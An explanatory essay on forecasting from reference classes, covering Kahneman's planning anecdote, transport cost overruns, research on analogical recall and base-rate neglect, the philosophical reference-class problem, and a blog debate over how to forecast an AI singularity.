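# Choosing historical cases to forecast sudden technological breakthroughs

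## What it means to forecast from past cases

Forecasting from past cases means estimating how a new undertaking will turn out by looking at how similar ones turned out before. Psychologists worked out the method in the 1970s, and government planners now use it to predict what railways and bridges will cost. People also use it, more loosely, to argue about whether a powerful new technology will arrive suddenly or only after decades of effort. They reach opposite answers because some start from the airplane and the atomic bomb, which took most of the world by surprise, and others start from fusion power, which is decades late.

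### Kahneman's textbook

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was running a project to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After meeting every Friday for about a year, the team had an outline of the syllabus and a couple of chapters. Kahneman, who tells the story in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the ministry. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

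Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. In an earlier version of the story, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, he asked Fox to picture those teams at the stage this one had reached and to count the years from there. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average.

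They carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

A few minutes before giving those figures, Fox had written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's, and he had never connected the two. Kahneman and a colleague, Amos Tversky, later named these kinds of forecast. The team's guess of about two years was an inside view, a forecast from the details of the case, such as the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. Fox's later figures gave an outside view, a forecast from the outcomes of similar past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to predict the new one, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. For curriculum teams a year into the work, the base rate of failure was 40 percent.

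The inside view went so wrong because many mishaps could delay the project, and at least one was likely to happen even though each was unlikely. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives the example of a building that opens on time only if no delivery runs late, no union strikes and the weather is good. With ten independent mishaps at 10 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65 percent. Kahneman's team met divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies, none of which anyone could have put in the plan. A forecaster who takes the outside view doesn't need to name such mishaps, because the other teams' completion times already include whatever went wrong for those teams.

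The story is better as an illustration than as evidence, because Fox's survey was one person's recollection and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke. It still supports the more modest claim that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far from it. The terms "inside view" and "outside view" have since picked up looser meanings that, unlike the original ones, don't produce a base rate. The EA Forum entry *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people on that site, a discussion board for the effective altruism movement, also use them for the contrast between thinking alone and taking other people's opinions into account.

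### From a set of cases to a number

A forecast of this kind has four steps: naming the event, assembling a class of similar past cases, counting their outcomes, and adjusting for what is special about the new case. The event must be named precisely. "Finish the textbook" could mean several things, so Kahneman specified delivering a complete draft to the ministry.

Adjustment is where people most easily smuggle the inside view back in, and Kahneman and Tversky proposed a formula to restrain them. Suppose an editor likes a manuscript and expects it to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. How much should the editor's enthusiasm count? That depends on how well such impressions have predicted sales. If the editor, shown two manuscripts, can pick the better seller 80 percent of the time, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The forecast then moves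 0.6 of the way from the class average to the editor's guess:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor who picks no better than chance scores zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book. Only an editor with perfect judgment should stick with 12,000. Kahneman and Tversky offered this method as a suggestion and acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for AI forecasters, still uses the same order, with instructions that have the AI establish the base rate before it looks at any specifics.

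### Why it works for railways

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, made the method into an official procedure (*From Nobel Prize to project management*, 2006). In 2004, he and the consultancy Cowi collected data on 172 finished road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels for the UK Department for Transport, and calculated how far each had overrun its budget. Half of the rail projects had overrun by no more than 40 percent, and four-fifths by no more than 57 percent. So a rail planner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget adds 57 percent to the estimate.

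The first test came that October, with a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies, which made about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Ove Arup instead multiplied the base cost by 1.57 and got £400 million, without having to predict what would go wrong. The tram project as a whole eventually overran by 52 percent in real terms, according to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018). That falls between the two rail figures, though a single project is weak evidence.

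Transport suits the method because it has many finished projects with known final costs (Flyvbjerg and Budzier consider 20 to 30 enough to start). These projects resemble one another and the new project. A city may never have built a tram, but as Flyvbjerg points out, most projects that are new to a place still use well-known technology. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects concluded in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) that the method outperforms other methods only if the cases are similar, the projects are large and the reference class is big enough. The firm holds Flyvbjerg's database and has a stake in the method, so the conditions it attaches are more telling than its praise.

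Estimates can shift even for rail projects, which are about as good a reference class as forecasters get. When the consultants enlarged the class from 46 projects to 355, the median overrun fell from 40 percent to 19 percent, though the overrun that four-fifths of projects stayed within barely changed, from 57 percent to 60. Differences in how the two teams prepared the data may explain some of this. Practitioners have a different complaint. The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) considers such adjustments of little value unless they distinguish accurately between projects, for example by geology or the permissions required. Each of those distinctions would leave fewer projects in the class from which to estimate overruns.

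### Two meanings of "representative"

A forecaster wants the past cases to be representative, but researchers use that word in different ways. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviews half a dozen of them. A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, with everything in the right proportions, or a set of typical specimens, however someone chose them. Only the miniature gives a base rate. If 40 percent of all curriculum teams fail, about 40 percent of the teams in the sample should have failed.

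It is hard to get a representative sample of past cases, even when nobody is choosing cases to support a conclusion. The project database behind *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), a study of cost overruns, probably understates typical overruns, because organizations that keep good records and agree to share them also tend to manage their projects better.

In psychology, representativeness refers to a heuristic that Kahneman and Tversky (1972) described in *Subjective Probability*, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. The standard example is Steve, who is shy, tidy and fond of detail. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, report that people rank Steve's possible occupations by resemblance, so they rank "librarian" high even though there are far more farmers than librarians. In a related experiment, they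 told one group that a set of personality sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. When a sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession, both groups put the chance that it described an engineer at about 50 percent. The correct answers were 70 percent for the first group and 30 percent for the second.

A new research program with brilliant staff, urgent funding and a clear physical principle may look just like the program that built the atomic bomb. But we can't learn from that resemblance how many other programs looked the same and failed. A comparison with one or a few past cases is an analogy. It may well suggest what to look for, but it includes too few cases to yield a base rate.

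### Four meanings of "sudden"

The event also needs a name, and "a sudden breakthrough" is a poor one, because it can mean at least four things:

- Little time passed between the idea and the first working device.
- A measured trend jumped. Such a jump is a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that it equals.
- People outside the project did not see it coming.
- Once the thing worked, it spread quickly.

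A technology can spread quickly and surprise many people after developing slowly, as chatbots did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by a widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users about two months later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 forecasting contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on two difficult tests and experts guessed even lower. Yet Alan Turing discussed machines that could hold a conversation in 1950, and researchers were training simple neural networks, the ancestors of the software behind ChatGPT, in the same decade. The release itself wasn't much of a jump in ability either, since ChatGPT ran on a close relative of models that OpenAI was already selling access to.

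Two years later the pattern reversed, and a measured score leapt without any adoption. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, from 2 percent to 25 percent within months of the test's release in November 2024. OpenAI had announced the model but had not yet released it to the public. The size of the leap is hard to judge because the test was too new to have an earlier trend, which would have shown how many years of progress the leap represented.

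A reference class built for one of these meanings gives no base rate for another. Someone who wants to know whether regulators will have time to react cares about surprise and adoption. Most lists of inventions record the interval between the first idea and the first device, which may be of very little use to them.

### Why breakthroughs are a hard case

Breakthroughs lack almost everything that makes railways easy to forecast. They are few, and they differ from one another. In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of an essentially unique problem, with little or no record of similar outcomes. Their partial remedy was to change the unit of comparison. The costs of developing two different technologies are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects exceeded their budgets are easier to compare, because they mostly reflect how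 realistic planners are.

Fusion planners now use this remedy. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* that the team behind STEP, a planned British prototype, borrows cases from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport because no one has completed a fusion power plant. Woodruff and colleagues doubt how well risks carry over from one field to another, but see no other practical way to correct for optimism. The STEP team is estimating cost overruns, and its unit of comparison is a project with a budget. It is much less clear what the equivalent unit would be for a discovery that nobody has scheduled.

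The boundaries are also vague. A bridge is finished when traffic crosses it, but it is less clear when work on a technology begins, what counts as an attempt, and how well the technology must work to count as a success. These choices can determine the forecast. One well-known model uses the record of past attempts at transformative technologies to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the model's central estimates range from the middle of the century to as early as the 2030s, depending largely on what the user counts as a trial and how fast research effort grows. The choice of class is also disputable, because any event belongs to many classes.

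Knowing the outcomes can also bias the choice of cases. An analyst can collect every railway a country built in some period before looking up the overruns, but someone listing great breakthroughs already knows how each one ended, and usually thought of it for that reason. A list of famous breakthroughs therefore has a success rate of 100 percent, whatever the odds were at the time. Kahneman and Tversky warned that experts looking back tend to recall surprises and memorable cases, and that hindsight makes outcomes seem more predictable than they were.

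Even with a perfect reference class, the method pulls forecasts toward the average, so it will rarely predict an outcome beyond anything in the record. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this because a forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly calling many ordinary cases exceptional, which they thought does more harm than good in most situations. This seems right for a publisher or a transport ministry, but less obviously so for a technology that would change a great deal if it arrived early, where a few false alarms might be worth accepting.

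## How forecasters come to pick an analogy

Forecasters usually recall one past case, judge it similar to the new one, and expect a similar outcome. Hardly anyone starts by assembling a class of past cases. Someone reads about a large research program, thinks of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and expects a result within a few years. Psychologists have studied these three steps in the laboratory. They mostly used stories and personality sketches rather than technologies, but the mistakes they found are easy to recognize in arguments about technology.

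### What comes to mind

Famous cases come to mind first. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) found in *Availability* that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, made up of either 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Those asked to recall the names remembered about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

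The airplane and the atomic bomb are the famous names among technologies, and few people remember the programs that petered out.

Recall also depends on similarity, often of the wrong kind. Suppose a patient has a stomach tumor that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that their combined strength destroys only the tumor. In one of the experiments in *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), only 8 percent of students who tried this problem without preparation found the answer.

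In another experiment, students first memorized three stories. In one, a general could not send his whole army down a single mined road to a fortress, so he divided it into small groups that converged from all sides. When the experimenters hinted that one of the stories might help with the tumor problem, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did, and perhaps only one of those three had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the story equally well. When Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, people who got no hint did no better than people who had never read the story.

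Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, tested what people recall when they read something new. Thirty students read a set of short stories and, a week later, read new ones and wrote down any story from the first set that came to mind. In one of the originals, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. One new version kept the plot but changed the characters: a small country survives a missile attack, sells the attacker some computers and gets a promise of peace. Another kept a bird and a hunter but changed the plot, so that the bird first gives away her feathers and the hunter then kills her with a bolt that carries them.

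New stories with similar characters reminded students of the original story 78 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for new stories with the same plot. In a second experiment, the rates were 53 and 12 percent. But when the students saw the pairs side by side and rated how well they could predict one story from the other, they gave the same-plot pairs 4.4 out of 5 and the pairs with similar characters 2.8. So they tended to recall the stories they considered a worse basis for prediction.

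In this research, surface similarity means that two cases involve similar people and things, while structural similarity means that they share the same cause-and-effect relationships. An outcome carries over from one case to another only if the causes do.

### Is memory really that superficial?

Psychologists disagree about whether people more readily recall cases that look similar or cases that share the same structure. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020), in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, objected that the lookalikes in the Karla experiment also shared most of the original plot and differed mainly in the ending. When they used new stories without this overlap, people recalled the structural match about four times as often as the lookalike. Trench, Tavernini and colleagues (2020), in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial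 Matches*, replied that the new lookalikes were too weak. They ran two experiments with lookalikes in which similar characters did similar things for different reasons. People recalled these lookalikes 96 or 97 percent of the time, but recalled the structural matches only 53 percent of the time in one experiment and 28 percent in the other. Lookalikes that shared only people and objects had no such advantage.

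A newer finding may reconcile some of this. In *Bridging the “retrieval gap”*, Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026) asked people which of their own memories came to mind as they read anecdotes, such as one about making up an excuse not to go to an art exhibition. People remembered other excuses more often than other outings of that kind. The same University of Geneva group has also reviewed about a hundred studies. According to Neuroscience News' *Memory Chooses Meaning Over Surface Similarities*, the group concludes that people recall events by structural similarity when they have a familiar category for the event and by surface similarity when they don't.

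Technology forecasters have familiar categories, such as "moonshot," "arms race" and "breakthrough," but these mostly describe how people organized the work or how it ended. Unlike "making up an excuse," which describes a pattern of motives and actions, "breakthrough" describes an ending, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict.

The entry on analogy in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes an experiment in which people had to make a persuasive argument and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the film when it resembled the situation both on the surface and in structure, compared with 30 percent when only the structure matched. The entry concludes that people get better at recalling purely structural matches as they learn a field, so a nuclear engineer may think of better precedents for a new reactor than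 a journalist would. But comparing the histories of unrelated technologies is a field of its own, and few of the people who make such comparisons have studied it.

### How resemblance pushes out the base rate

After thinking of a case, the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give the likeness. People give it far too much, as the supposed librarian Steve suggested. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) measured this in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, in their experiment with the engineers and lawyers. One group of 85 people believed that 30 of the 100 men were engineers, and another group of 86 believed that 70 were. Both groups read the same five descriptions, which they believed had been drawn at random, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful father of four who took no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical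 puzzles. Across all five descriptions, the estimates averaged 50 percent in the group that believed there were 30 engineers and 55 percent in the group that believed there were 70.

They should have been much further apart. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer equal the odds before anyone reads the description, multiplied by a factor for how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers. Both groups read the same description, so that factor cancels out when we divide one group's odds by the other's:

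(70/30) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 5.44.

If the probability that the person described is an engineer is 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1) when engineers are scarce, it should be about 84 percent (odds of 5.44 to 1) when they are common, not 55 percent.

The participants knew how to use a base rate. When they knew nothing about a man, they gave the correct answers of 30 and 70 percent. But they stopped using the base rate as soon as they had a description, even an uninformative one.

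In the same paper, 114 graduate students in psychology read a personality sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather dull student with a taste for corny puns, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. Their ranking correlated at 0.97 with other people's ranking of how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each field, and at −0.65 with estimates of how many students each field had. More than 95 percent thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, which by those estimates had about three times as many students. Yet they expected the personality tests behind the sketch to identify the right field only 23 percent of the time.

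Kahneman and Tversky tested whether a warning would help, using a different set of sketches. They told some people that predictions from such sketches were right 55 percent of the time, and told others 27 percent. The people who heard the lower figure were less confident in their first choices (56 percent on average, against 70), but their rankings were no closer to the base rates. Similarly, a remark about the limits of analogy may make a forecaster sound more modest without improving the forecast.

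Later work qualified the result but didn't overturn it. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) had people draw the descriptions themselves instead of taking the experimenters' word that the draw was random. Their estimates came closer to Bayes' rule than to neglect of the base rate. So people can combine a base rate with a description if they see why the base rate applies. Someone forecasting a technology is worse off than either group, because nobody draws historical analogies at random and forecasters usually aren't given a base rate.

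### Carrying over the wrong lesson

People can remember a case accurately and still draw a bad inference from it. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to solve the general's problem for themselves before they worked on the tumor problem. Of the 24 who had suggested sending small groups down one road one after another, 10 later suggested spreading the radiation out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading it out doesn't work, because the healthy tissue receives the same treatment as the tumor.

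An analogy can also keep people from thinking of other ideas. In a separate experiment, students who had read how the general captured the fortress offered an average of 1.2 solutions to the tumor problem besides the one the story suggests, while students who had read no story offered 2.1. This does no harm when the analogy is right, but a forecaster usually doesn't know whether it is.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found much the same among the American leaders who decided to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965. Khong drew on declassified documents and interviews with former officials. The leaders compared Vietnam with Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 and, above all, with the Korean War. Korea looked like an obvious match because it was also a divided Asian country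 bordering China, with a communist north and a non-communist south.

Khong argues that the comparison with the Korean War shaped both the decision to fight in Vietnam and the way the United States fought. American troops had saved South Korea, so officials expected that they could save South Vietnam. But the American advance toward the Chinese border had brought China into the Korean War, so officials escalated gradually and rejected the heavier attacks on the north that some military leaders wanted.

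George Ball, the under secretary of state, had already criticized the comparison with Korea in a memo of October 1964. The Korean War began with an open invasion by a large army, whereas the communists in Vietnam relied on slow infiltration. South Korea had a stable government, and the United States had fought there with a United Nations mandate and many allies. Ball preferred the comparison with the French war in Vietnam. Other officials showed that they could find differences when they disliked an analogy's conclusion, answering that France had been a colonial power, divided at home.

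Sceptics suspect that politicians choose a policy first and then an analogy to sell it. Khong's best reply is that officials relied on Korea in private meetings as well as in speeches, and that the comparison explains the particular form of intervention they chose. Still, his study of one disastrous war shows how analogies can mislead, not how often they do, since decisions that an apt analogy improved attract much less attention.

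### Making experts list several cases

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tried to make better use of analogies instead of discouraging them. In their procedure, each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates how similar each one is to the new case, and matches its outcome to one of the new case's possible outcomes. An administrator, not the expert, then derives the forecast from these answers.

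They tested it on eight conflicts, asking experts to predict what the parties would decide. The conflicts in this line of research included a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria and a quarrel between football players and management. The figures for students and for chance come from a companion study by the same researchers. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, from the operations research society INFORMS, summarizes that study.

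| Who made the forecasts, and how | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Students, unaided | 29% |
| Experts, unaided | 32% |
| Experts, structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The gain from 32 to 46 percent is large for a change that takes so little effort. Thinking harder is no substitute. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* describes a later study in which people imagined themselves in each party's role before forecasting, and experts still got only 31 percent right. The 60 percent figure deserves more caution, because experts who can name two close cases and have lived through one of them may know more about that kind of conflict and might have done better under any method.

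Forecasting conflicts also differs greatly from forecasting technologies. The experts chose from a short list of possible decisions, and strikes and border disputes have plenty of precedents. A technology forecaster usually wants a date, and hardly anyone has direct experience of a comparable breakthrough. The procedure also relies on experts to recall cases, and famous ones come to mind first. Asking for several cases and rating each should reduce the influence of a single vivid story. This is a reason to expect some benefit with technologies, but it is not evidence of one.

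### A new energy source and the atomic bomb

Suppose a government launches an urgent program to generate electricity from very deep rock. New drills would vaporize rock with microwaves to reach depths hot enough to run a power station almost anywhere. The program has several billion dollars, a national laboratory, distinguished physicists and a rival abroad. A forecaster wants to know when the first station will sell electricity at a competitive price.

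The forecaster thinks at once of the atomic bomb because it resembles the deep-rock power program on the surface. Both have physicists, money, a feared rival and an unfamiliar source of energy. The first bomb exploded about six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission, so the forecaster concludes that deep-rock power is less than a decade away. But a program with all four of these features could take anywhere from six to sixty years.

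Comparing structure means asking why the bomb came quickly and whether the same causes apply to deep drilling. A nuclear chain reaction sustains itself once enough of the right material is in one place. Nothing comparable happens in a borehole, where each further kilometer is hotter and harder to drill than the last. The bomb's buyer also cared little about cost and needed it to work only once, while a power station has to run for decades and compete with gas and solar power. But the Manhattan Project saved time by pursuing several ways of making its material in parallel, and a well-funded drilling program could likewise test several drills at once. The comparison therefore gives some reason to think that money will speed up the work, but no reason to expect success in six or seven years.

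A forecaster who searches by structure will look for technologies that had to become cheap one well at a time, such as shale gas. Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, worked on the Barnett Shale for about 17 years before it found a cheap way to extract the gas. Using that precedent lengthens the forecast from less than a decade to nearly two. Shale gas is a better analogy than the bomb, but it is still a single case, and the forecaster has probably heard of it because it worked.

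## Why one event fits many reference classes

Shale gas is a better precedent for deep-rock power than the atomic bomb, but a careful forecaster would want a whole class of cases. The deep-rock program is a drilling project, a new source of electricity and a government crash program. It belongs equally to all three classes, and each has its own base rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem.

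### Venn's consumptive Englishman

In the nineteenth century the English logician John Venn explained the problem with an imaginary man called John Smith, who is 30, lives in India and has cancer. Suppose an insurer wants to know Smith's chance of living another year. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 of every 100 men aged 30 survive the year, compared with 90 of every 100 residents of India and 20 of every 100 men with cancer.

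Each figure describes a different group of people, so they can all be correct. They conflict only when someone wants a single number for Smith, and nothing about him determines which group is the right one. Venn advised choosing a class that resembles the individual in as many respects as possible and still contains plenty of cases, but narrowing a class to make its cases more similar also leaves fewer of them. For example, an insurer estimating the chance that a house burns down could look at all buildings, only at homes, or only at wooden homes with stoves.

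Choosing a class is harder when neither class contains the other. Venn imagined that a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). An English person with consumption belongs to both classes, and the two rates support opposite predictions about whether the stay would help.

Suppose that 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives travel to the island, and that 100 travelers belong to both groups. The island harms 900 of the English and helps the other 100, while it helps 900 of the consumptives and harms the other 100. The 100 English people who benefit may be the 100 who have consumption, in which case Smith should go. But it may instead be that the 100 consumptives who are harmed are the English ones, in which case he should stay home. Both possibilities fit both statistics, so his chance of benefiting could be anything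 from 0 to 100 percent.

Venn supposed that most people would go by the state of Smith's lungs, because lungs probably matter more to health than birthplace does. That choice is sensible, but it relies on medical knowledge that neither table contains. The forecaster has to know something about causes before counting cases, so the outside view already includes a little of the inside view.

Either table would work for an insurance company until the English consumptives noticed that they paid less if they applied as consumptives. Their choice would then make the tables wrong. People who promote a new technology can similarly present it as a member of whichever class has the better record.

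### Reichenbach's rule and where it fails

In 1938 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For a man of forty with tuberculosis, that means other men of forty with tuberculosis, rather than everyone of forty or everyone with tuberculosis. A cautious doctor will narrow the class further with an X-ray. The first letter of the patient's name would also narrow it, but the doctor can ignore that because it makes no difference to the death rate.

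The rule has a simple justification. Suppose half of all patients recover. A doctor who predicts recovery for everyone is right half the time. Now suppose a test divides the patients into two equal groups, with recovery rates of 25 and 75 percent. If the doctor predicts death in the first group and recovery in the second, 75 percent of the predictions are right.

But a class can always be narrowed until it contains only the patient. Only the requirement that the statistics be reliable limits the narrowing, and the rule doesn't say how many cases are enough. British transport planners face this problem whenever they consider separating rail projects by geology. The rule also fails for Smith in Madeira, because he belongs to two candidate classes and there are no statistics on people who belong to both. Reichenbach's followers generally hold that no inference is possible in such a case. Paul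 Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion often is possible. But his argument concerns cases in which the frequencies in both classes are accurately known, and for technological breakthroughs we may not have an accurate frequency for either class.

The rule of preferring narrow reference classes to wide ones is of little help in forecasting AGI. The narrowest class, earlier arrivals of AGI, is empty, so a forecaster has to widen it. They could include other achievements in AI, other technologies that changed the whole economy, or other increases in the intelligence of life on Earth, and the rule doesn't determine which to choose.

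Reichenbach argued that even a decision about an event that happens only once belongs to a long series of decisions about different things, and that someone who always bets on the more probable outcome will be right most often over the whole series. This is a good reason to use probabilities for a unique event, but it doesn't determine which reference class the probability should come from.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A hospital that predicts outcomes for thousands of patients can check whether its predictions are too high for older patients, for smokers or for older smokers, but there are too few breakthroughs to check forecasts of them in the same way.

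Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that asking an expert for a probability instead of counting cases does not avoid the difficulty. Philosophers had treated the problem as a defect, perhaps a fatal one, of the theory that a probability is a frequency. Hájek replies that rival theories have versions of it too. If probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, someone must decide which evidence to include. If it measures the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, someone must decide what belongs to the set-up.

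A theory that requires only that people's beliefs be consistent avoids the reference class problem, but it gives no reason to base decisions on the resulting probabilities. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. A person has one chance of surviving given that they are 30 and another given that they have cancer, and there is no further "true" chance. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but as Hájek concedes, we still have to decide which of these chances to act on. An expert who answers "about 20 percent" has also made that decision, probably without mentioning it.

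### Three classes for one singularity

Between 2008 and 2010, several bloggers argued about whether to expect a "singularity," roughly meaning a sudden and enormous acceleration of change caused by AI. They agreed on most of the historical facts but assigned the event to reference classes with very different outcomes.

A blogger with the username taw put the singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil." By taw's count, none of these beliefs had come true, so taw saw no need to look at the arguments for the singularity.

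Predictions that the world will be transformed are a useful reference class, since people who make them are usually wrong. But the class consists of beliefs, so its record is evidence about believers and only indirectly about machines. Its success rate of zero is also suspect, because we tend to leave out the predictions that came true. Someone who predicted in 1800 that steam power would remake the world was right, and we tend to call such a person farsighted instead of counting the prediction in the class.

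The economist Robin Hanson looked at growth instead. In Hanson's account, long periods of steady growth ended a few times in history, when a much faster kind of growth appeared with little warning. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) attributes the figures below to Hanson, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others by division.

| What grew | Starting around | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous row |
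|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains, in size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters, in number | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farmers, in number | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| The industrial economy | AD 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | about 15 times at first, 57 by now |

Hanson derived from this series a next stage in which the economy would double every one to two weeks. The exact figure depends on the method of extrapolation. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by 270, 150 or 57 gives about three weeks, five weeks or three months. Almost anyone would call any of these a sudden breakthrough, and they all differ greatly from taw's answer.

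Even so, this class is strange because it has only three transitions, and the thing that grows changes from brain size to population to economic output. By the standards Flyvbjerg applies to railways, it is closer to a set of analogies than to a source of base rates.

Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, then named a third class, huge changes to optimization, the process that produces better designs. Its two earlier members were the origin of life, which started natural selection, and the arrival of humans, who could design things deliberately. The lesson of this class was that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative."

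Yudkowsky offered this class to show how easily anyone can find one that suits their conclusion, not as a serious rival. He called this game "reference class tennis." After the event, the right class will seem obvious. If a single AI rapidly improves itself, people will compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they will compare that to the invention of agriculture, and if nothing happens, they will compare the excitement to the prophecies in the Book of Daniel. Before the event, though, choosing one of these comparisons amounts to choosing a forecast.

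The same thing happened when the discussion turned to aliens. One commenter thought the obvious reference class for a future meeting with aliens was past meetings between peoples. Another asked why one shouldn't instead use the same history to show a trend of meetings growing more peaceful as technology advanced, and extrapolate to extremely peaceful aliens.

In a related discussion, a defender of forecasting from history pointed out that the method can work over long periods. People have repeatedly predicted that a shortage of coal, food or oil would stop economic growth, but anyone who looked at previous 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected growth of 2 or 3 percent a year to continue. Yudkowsky answered with the examples of powered flight, nuclear weapons and the moon landing, none of which had happened before. The defender replied that none of them had changed the rate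 of growth. Each had a point, because the defender was forecasting a growth rate and Yudkowsky was forecasting inventions.

### Draws from the same barrel

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for some things. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to hand in their essays ten days early but handed them in one day early, as they said they had usually done.

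Yudkowsky argued that these forecasts work because each new essay is like another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. This suggests that a forecaster can rely on a class, and stop collecting arguments, if there are many past cases, similar forces were at work in all of them, and the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Essays meet these conditions, but Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI plainly did not. He preferred to reason about its causes and accept that this would produce only weak and vague predictions.

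If a reference class is mixed enough, almost any case can meet the requirement that it differ from the class's members no more than they differ from each other. The growth of animal brains has so little in common with the growth of farming that AI may well be no more different from either than they are from each other. Hanson's class fails mainly because it has so few cases, and because it is doubtful that the same forces made brains, populations and economies grow faster. Yudkowsky's class of two cases fails for the same reasons.

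Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the argument, since he had spent much time on Yudkowsky's other reasons. He also rejected the sharp line between inside and outside views. He argued that all forecasters describe the world with abstractions, and that the important difference is how well grounded those abstractions are. "Population" and "doubling time" are close to the surface, and people in many fields have found them useful. "Intelligence" and "self-improving," which Yudkowsky's argument relied on, are deeper and need longer chains of inference. Hanson wanted to know what these terms left out and how well earlier forecasters had done with them.

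This reply improves on counting cases, because it gives the two sides something to investigate. Yudkowsky wondered what was supposed to happen after one person said that his class was better because his abstractions were closer to the surface. He suggested replacing labels such as "growth mode" with the bare events, such as people starting to plant crops and their numbers then doubling every 860 years. We could then ask how much we can learn from those events about a computer program that rewrites itself, which he thought was very little.

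Removing the labels is good practice for any reference class, and it would expose the weaknesses of taw's as quickly as those of Hanson's. It doesn't fully settle the dispute, however, because a reader who believes that economies follow the same laws whatever drives them will still find the crops informative.

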